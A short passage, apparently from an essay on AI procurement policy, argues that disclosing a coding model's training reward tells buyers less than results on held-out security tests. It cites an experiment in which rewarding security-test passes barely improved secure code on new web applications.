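For a coding model, disclosing the objective would mean publishing what the developer rewarded in training, such as how much of the reward depended on security tests and who wrote those tests. Buyers would need an auditor to confirm it. Even an accurate account would not show what the model learnt. In the SecureVibe experiment, rewarding the model for passing security tests barely changed the share of its working code that was secure on new web applications. Buyers would learn more from the results of security tests that the developer had not used in training.
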